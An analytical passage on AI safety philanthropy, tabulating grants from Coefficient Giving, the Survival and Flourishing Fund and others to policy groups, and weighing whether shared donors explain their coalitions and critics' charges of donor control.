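Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest donor in the field. It mostly directs the money of Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025, compared with $60 million from Longview Philanthropy. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund is smaller but supports more of the groups in this history. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.3 million in recommended grants, including grants to five of the eight organizations below.

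The table lists known grants since 2022 and one older grant to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). A dash means that no grant is known, though there may have been one.

| Organization | Coefficient Giving | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Other donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS | $5.2 million (2022), $5.9 million (2023) | $893,000 (2023), $434,000 (2025) | About $21,000 from FLI (2024) |
| CAIS Action Fund | — | $600,000 (2023), $1.6 million (2024), $772,000 (2025) | — |
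| Encode | — | $516,000 (2025) | $250,000 from FLI (2024); undisclosed amounts from at least five foundations and funds |
| ARI and its sister charity | $6 million over two years | None in 2025 | — |
| FLI | $1.2 million (2015) | None in 2025 | — |
| Secure AI Project | — | $520,000 (2025) | Individuals and nonprofits, amounts undisclosed |
| Economic Security Project | — | None in 2025 | — |
| MIRI | — | $215,000 (2025), plus up to $1.4 million if other donors matched it | — |

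Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records the first grant to CAIS, and Open Philanthropy added $4 million the following April. ARI's figure combines two equal Open Philanthropy grants, *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* and *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support*. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Inc* documents the 2024 grant to the Action Fund, and its *Grant to Center for AI Safety* documents FLI's small grant to CAIS.

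The 2025 figures for CAIS and the Secure AI Project are higher than the $289,000 and $383,000 the fund's evaluators recommended, because both groups had already received larger advances and the fund counts the excess as money distributed.

The table probably understates how much the groups' funding overlaps. Coefficient Giving says that in policy work it typically advises other donors on their own giving, so two groups may have different donors who share an adviser. The table's most important gap is the donors of Economic Security Project, whose California affiliate sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The table also leaves out the 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expected to announce its main grants that September.

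### Donors and alliances compared

| Pair | Known common donor | Worked together on | Stayed apart on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode and the CAIS Action Fund | Tallinn | SB 1047, the 2026 Senate letter | The main moratorium letters |
| Encode and the Secure AI Project | Tallinn | SB 53, the Senate letter | The main moratorium letters |
| Encode and MIRI | Tallinn | Nothing known | Both California bills, the moratorium letters |
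| Encode and Economic Security Project or its affiliate | None | Both California bills, a moratorium letter, the Senate letter | Nothing major |
| Encode and ARI | None | The moratorium letters, the Senate letter | Their responses to the FRONTIER Act |
| CAIS and ARI | Open Philanthropy | Nothing known, though the Action Fund and ARI both signed the Senate letter | The moratorium letters, the statement against Anthropic |

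Encode's two most durable alliances are with groups that share no known donor with it. Encode worked closely with ARI against the moratorium, but Coefficient Giving, which supports ARI, is not among the seven institutional funders listed on Encode's *Donate* page. MIRI received the largest award of the five organizations that Tallinn supported in 2025, but there is no sign that it worked with Encode.

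Shared funding could explain one part of the history, since Encode's co-sponsors from within AI safety, the Action Fund and the Secure AI Project, both received Tallinn's money. But those groups also share staff, a subject and an outlook, so it is hard to say what difference the money made.

Funding from AI safety donors explains even less about the broad coalitions. At least four of the 20 organizations on the September 2026 Senate letter had received grants from Tallinn's fund in 2025: Encode, the Action Fund, the Secure AI Project and the research group FAR.AI. Most of the others work mainly on consumer protection, children or democracy, and none of them is on the fund's 2025 list.

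Groups like these have their own donors. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a pool of money from ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar Network, meant to support the communities closest to AI's effects. Mozilla, whose foundation is one of the ten, also signed Demand Progress's letter against the moratorium.

The Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, a donor from outside AI safety, may have helped Encode find partners. It funds Encode, and two of Encode's closest allies are youth groups, Design It For Us and the Young People's Alliance. If the fund supports them too, it could have introduced them to Encode. That would be better evidence for the funder explanation than anything in the table, because these groups come from different movements and had less reason to know each other.

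### Did donors ask for joint work?

The known grants contain no sign of such a request. Open Philanthropy described its money for CAIS, ARI and ARI's sister charity as "general support", which a group can spend on whatever it thinks best. FLI used the same term for its grant to Encode, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund used it for all five of its grantees in the table. A donor could still make suggestions in private, and a group that hoped for another grant might follow them.

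Tallinn's fund also chooses grantees in an unusual way that makes it less likely to assemble a bloc. Its evaluators, called recommenders, each estimate how valuable additional money would be to each applicant. Tallinn decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and an algorithm turns the estimates into grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained that this favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that all of them find acceptable.

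The 2025 results support this. The fund divided its 12 evaluators into a main group of six and two groups of three, one concerned with fairness and the other with freedom. The freedom group accounted for $504,000 of Encode's $516,000 and almost all of MIRI's award, while the main group accounted for most of the Action Fund's award. In late 2023, Tallinn's money had gone to both the Action Fund, which was about to sponsor a bill that let AI development continue, and PauseAI, which wanted to halt it. The Action Fund received far more, $600,000 to PauseAI's $20,000, but a donor who required grantees to agree would not have funded both.

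The evaluators may matter more than the money. They discuss applicants with each other, and several are prominent in the field. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, MIRI's chief executive and president, were both in the main group in 2025, which recommended only $46,000 for MIRI and $12,000 for Encode. Zvi Mowshowitz was in the freedom group that year and the year before. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten was also an evaluator in the round that gave the Action Fund $1.6 million, which is relevant when weighing his favorable history of SB 1047. The fund gives evaluators a reason to learn about each other's work, but no known alliance began there.

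Good Ventures seems to select the groups it supports by political outlook, though only mildly. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Open Philanthropy staff member lukeprog wrote that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some right-of-center AI policy work. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors. ARI, a Coefficient grantee, still worked with conservatives against the moratorium.

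### Did cooperation follow the grants?

The start of SB 1047 best supports the funder explanation. Tallinn's $600,000 reached the Action Fund around the time it was founded in 2023, and the bill appeared the following February. If the grant arrived before the end of 2023, it provided about 83 percent of the Action Fund's revenue that year. Without the grant, the Action Fund might not have existed for Senator Wiener to approach.

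That would mean Tallinn funded one of the sponsors, but it doesn't explain how they came together. Wiener recruited all three himself, and one of them, Economic Security California Action, has no known link to Tallinn.

FLI's grant to Encode is harder to interpret because FLI was both a donor and an ally. FLI's *2024 Grants* lists Encode as a recipient, and its *Encode* (2025) gives the amount as $250,000. In 2025 FLI supported SB 53 and signed one of Encode's letters against the moratorium. But FLI had already backed Encode's earlier bill, SB 1047, in April 2024, so it may have funded Encode because the two were working for the same law. FLI also did not sign Encode's letters of 21 May and 27 June 2025, so the grant did not make joint signing routine.

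CAIS provides a test in the other direction because it lost a large donor. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it a final $1.9 million to cover about a year of operations. Neither Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* (2023) nor Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) gives a reason for the exit. Four months after the grant, CAIS's Action Fund began its most ambitious joint project, SB 1047, although CAIS's alliances should have weakened if they had depended on Open Philanthropy's money. The Action Fund was largely absent from the letters of 2025 but returned for the Senate letter of 2026, and nothing in its known funding matches those changes.

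### The charge that one network runs the movement

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety, critics of the AI safety movement argued that its donors controlled it. The commentator Bass (2026) described an "Anthropic Network" that ran a "regulatory capture machine". He alleged that Good Ventures owned Anthropic shares worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. According to Bass, the foundation uses this wealth to fund journalism about AI dangers through the Tarbell Center and to fund METR, the independent evaluator that Amodei has proposed for testing Anthropic's models. Bass concluded that these organizations depend on Anthropic's success and cannot judge it independently.

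If his figures are right, there is a conflict of interest. A donor whose fortune grows with Anthropic's share price has a financial reason to prefer rules the company can accept, and the donor's grantees know where the money comes from. METR in particular should want donors with no such stake, since its judgments are only useful if people trust them.

But Bass claims much more than his evidence supports. He writes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", though by his own account the money comes from a foundation that owns shares. METR publicly questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report the following month, as Mowshowitz noted. The timing is also a problem for Bass's theory, because Open Philanthropy gave CAIS about $11 million in 2022 and 2023, well before the rise in share value that he says drives the whole system.

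Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, gave the movement's most direct reply. He described similar accusations, including that safety advocates were running a paid influence campaign for left-wing or "globalist" ends. He wrote that these claims had gained influence with politicians and the White House, and that, in his view, industry insiders and political groups were deliberately spreading them. Johnston is not a neutral observer, since he runs the Midas Project, which OpenAI had subpoenaed. He acknowledged that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism.

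Showing that the critics have backers of their own does not answer their criticism, though. Alexander responded to the criticism itself by pointing out that AI experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as those who work there. In the survey he cites, 72 percent of researchers wanted AI safety research to be given higher priority. This is a good reply to the claim that companies or donors invented the danger. But money can also determine which worried people get an office in Washington, and a survey of researchers has no bearing on that.

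Following donors from one organization to the next can also connect almost anybody. The Packard Foundation and Omidyar Network, for example, both help fund Humanity AI. Packard also supports a research fund whose other donors include Tallinn, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Bass's method would therefore place Omidyar Network and OpenAI in the same network. To show control, he would need cases in which a grantee changed its position to suit a donor, and he offers none.

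### Money from AI companies

Some groups refuse company money. Encode accepts nothing from corporations, foreign governments or executives of frontier AI companies, but it takes donations from ordinary employees and says it has received them from employees at every frontier company. The Secure AI Project also turns down corporate and foreign government money, according to Longterm Wiki.

These rules still allow indirect ties. Encode and the Secure AI Project have both taken money from Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Nothing suggests that he used his grants to protect the company. CAIS, which he also funds, organized the MisAnthropic Statement. Its first signers included Soares of MIRI and Tristan Harris, whose Center for Humane Technology received $468,000 from Tallinn's fund in 2025.

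The AI Safety Fund takes money directly from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but it pays for research and independent testing, not lobbying. Anthropic's political spending is a more obvious concern. In February 2026 the company announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, part of the political operation of ARI's president, Brad Carson. That is more than three times Coefficient Giving's known grants to ARI and its sister charity. The money did not go to ARI, but Carson now had a professional reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

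ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what such companies gain from warning about their own products. The warnings might make advocates friendlier to them, but ARI and Anthropic still disagreed that autumn about how far federal law should override state AI laws.

### Fear of losing money

Dan Hendrycks, the head of CAIS, made the most specific claim about donors' influence. He said in November 2026 that some groups privately backed the MisAnthropic Statement but did not sign it because they feared harming their relationships or losing future funding. He did not name the groups, and none is known to have confirmed his account.

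Hendrycks was in a good position to know, since CAIS led the statement and would have heard excuses from people who declined. He also had a reason to believe in silent supporters, because they made his coalition look larger than its list of signatories. And someone declining politely may well say they agree but can't sign.

The signatures give his claim some support. Leaders of CAIS, FLI, MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI were all on the first day's list, and none of those organizations is known to have had a Coefficient grant in the preceding three years. Nobody from ARI, which Coefficient has funded, was listed. If Bass is right about Good Ventures' shares, signing would have meant attacking one of the foundation's most valuable assets the day before it began trading.

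The groups also had more money to lose than ever. Coefficient Giving, Longview, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic expected to give about $1.7 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from $490 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which warns of some double counting. The OpenAI Foundation alone expected to give $250 million, up from nothing. Anthropic's employees were about to own shares that they could eventually sell to fund donations, and a group such as Encode, which accepts donations from employees, could hope to receive some of that money.

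Encode is nonetheless a poor fit for the claim. It has no known Coefficient grant, and the AI safety donors it names, Tallinn's fund and FLI, also supported or employed people who signed. Encode was also willing to criticize Anthropic in public. Nathan Calvin did so in October over the company's leaked draft bill, and Amodei himself replied. Objecting to a bill is much milder than calling a company unsafe, but a group desperate to please Anthropic's shareholders would probably have avoided both.

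Hendrycks also combined two different motives. A group that fears for its funding is responding to donors, whereas one that fears for its relationships may want Anthropic's help with the next bill, as Encode had with SB 53. The second group would have stayed silent even if all its donors opposed the company. ARI could have had either motive, or it could have disagreed with the statement, and its known donors would be the same in all three cases.
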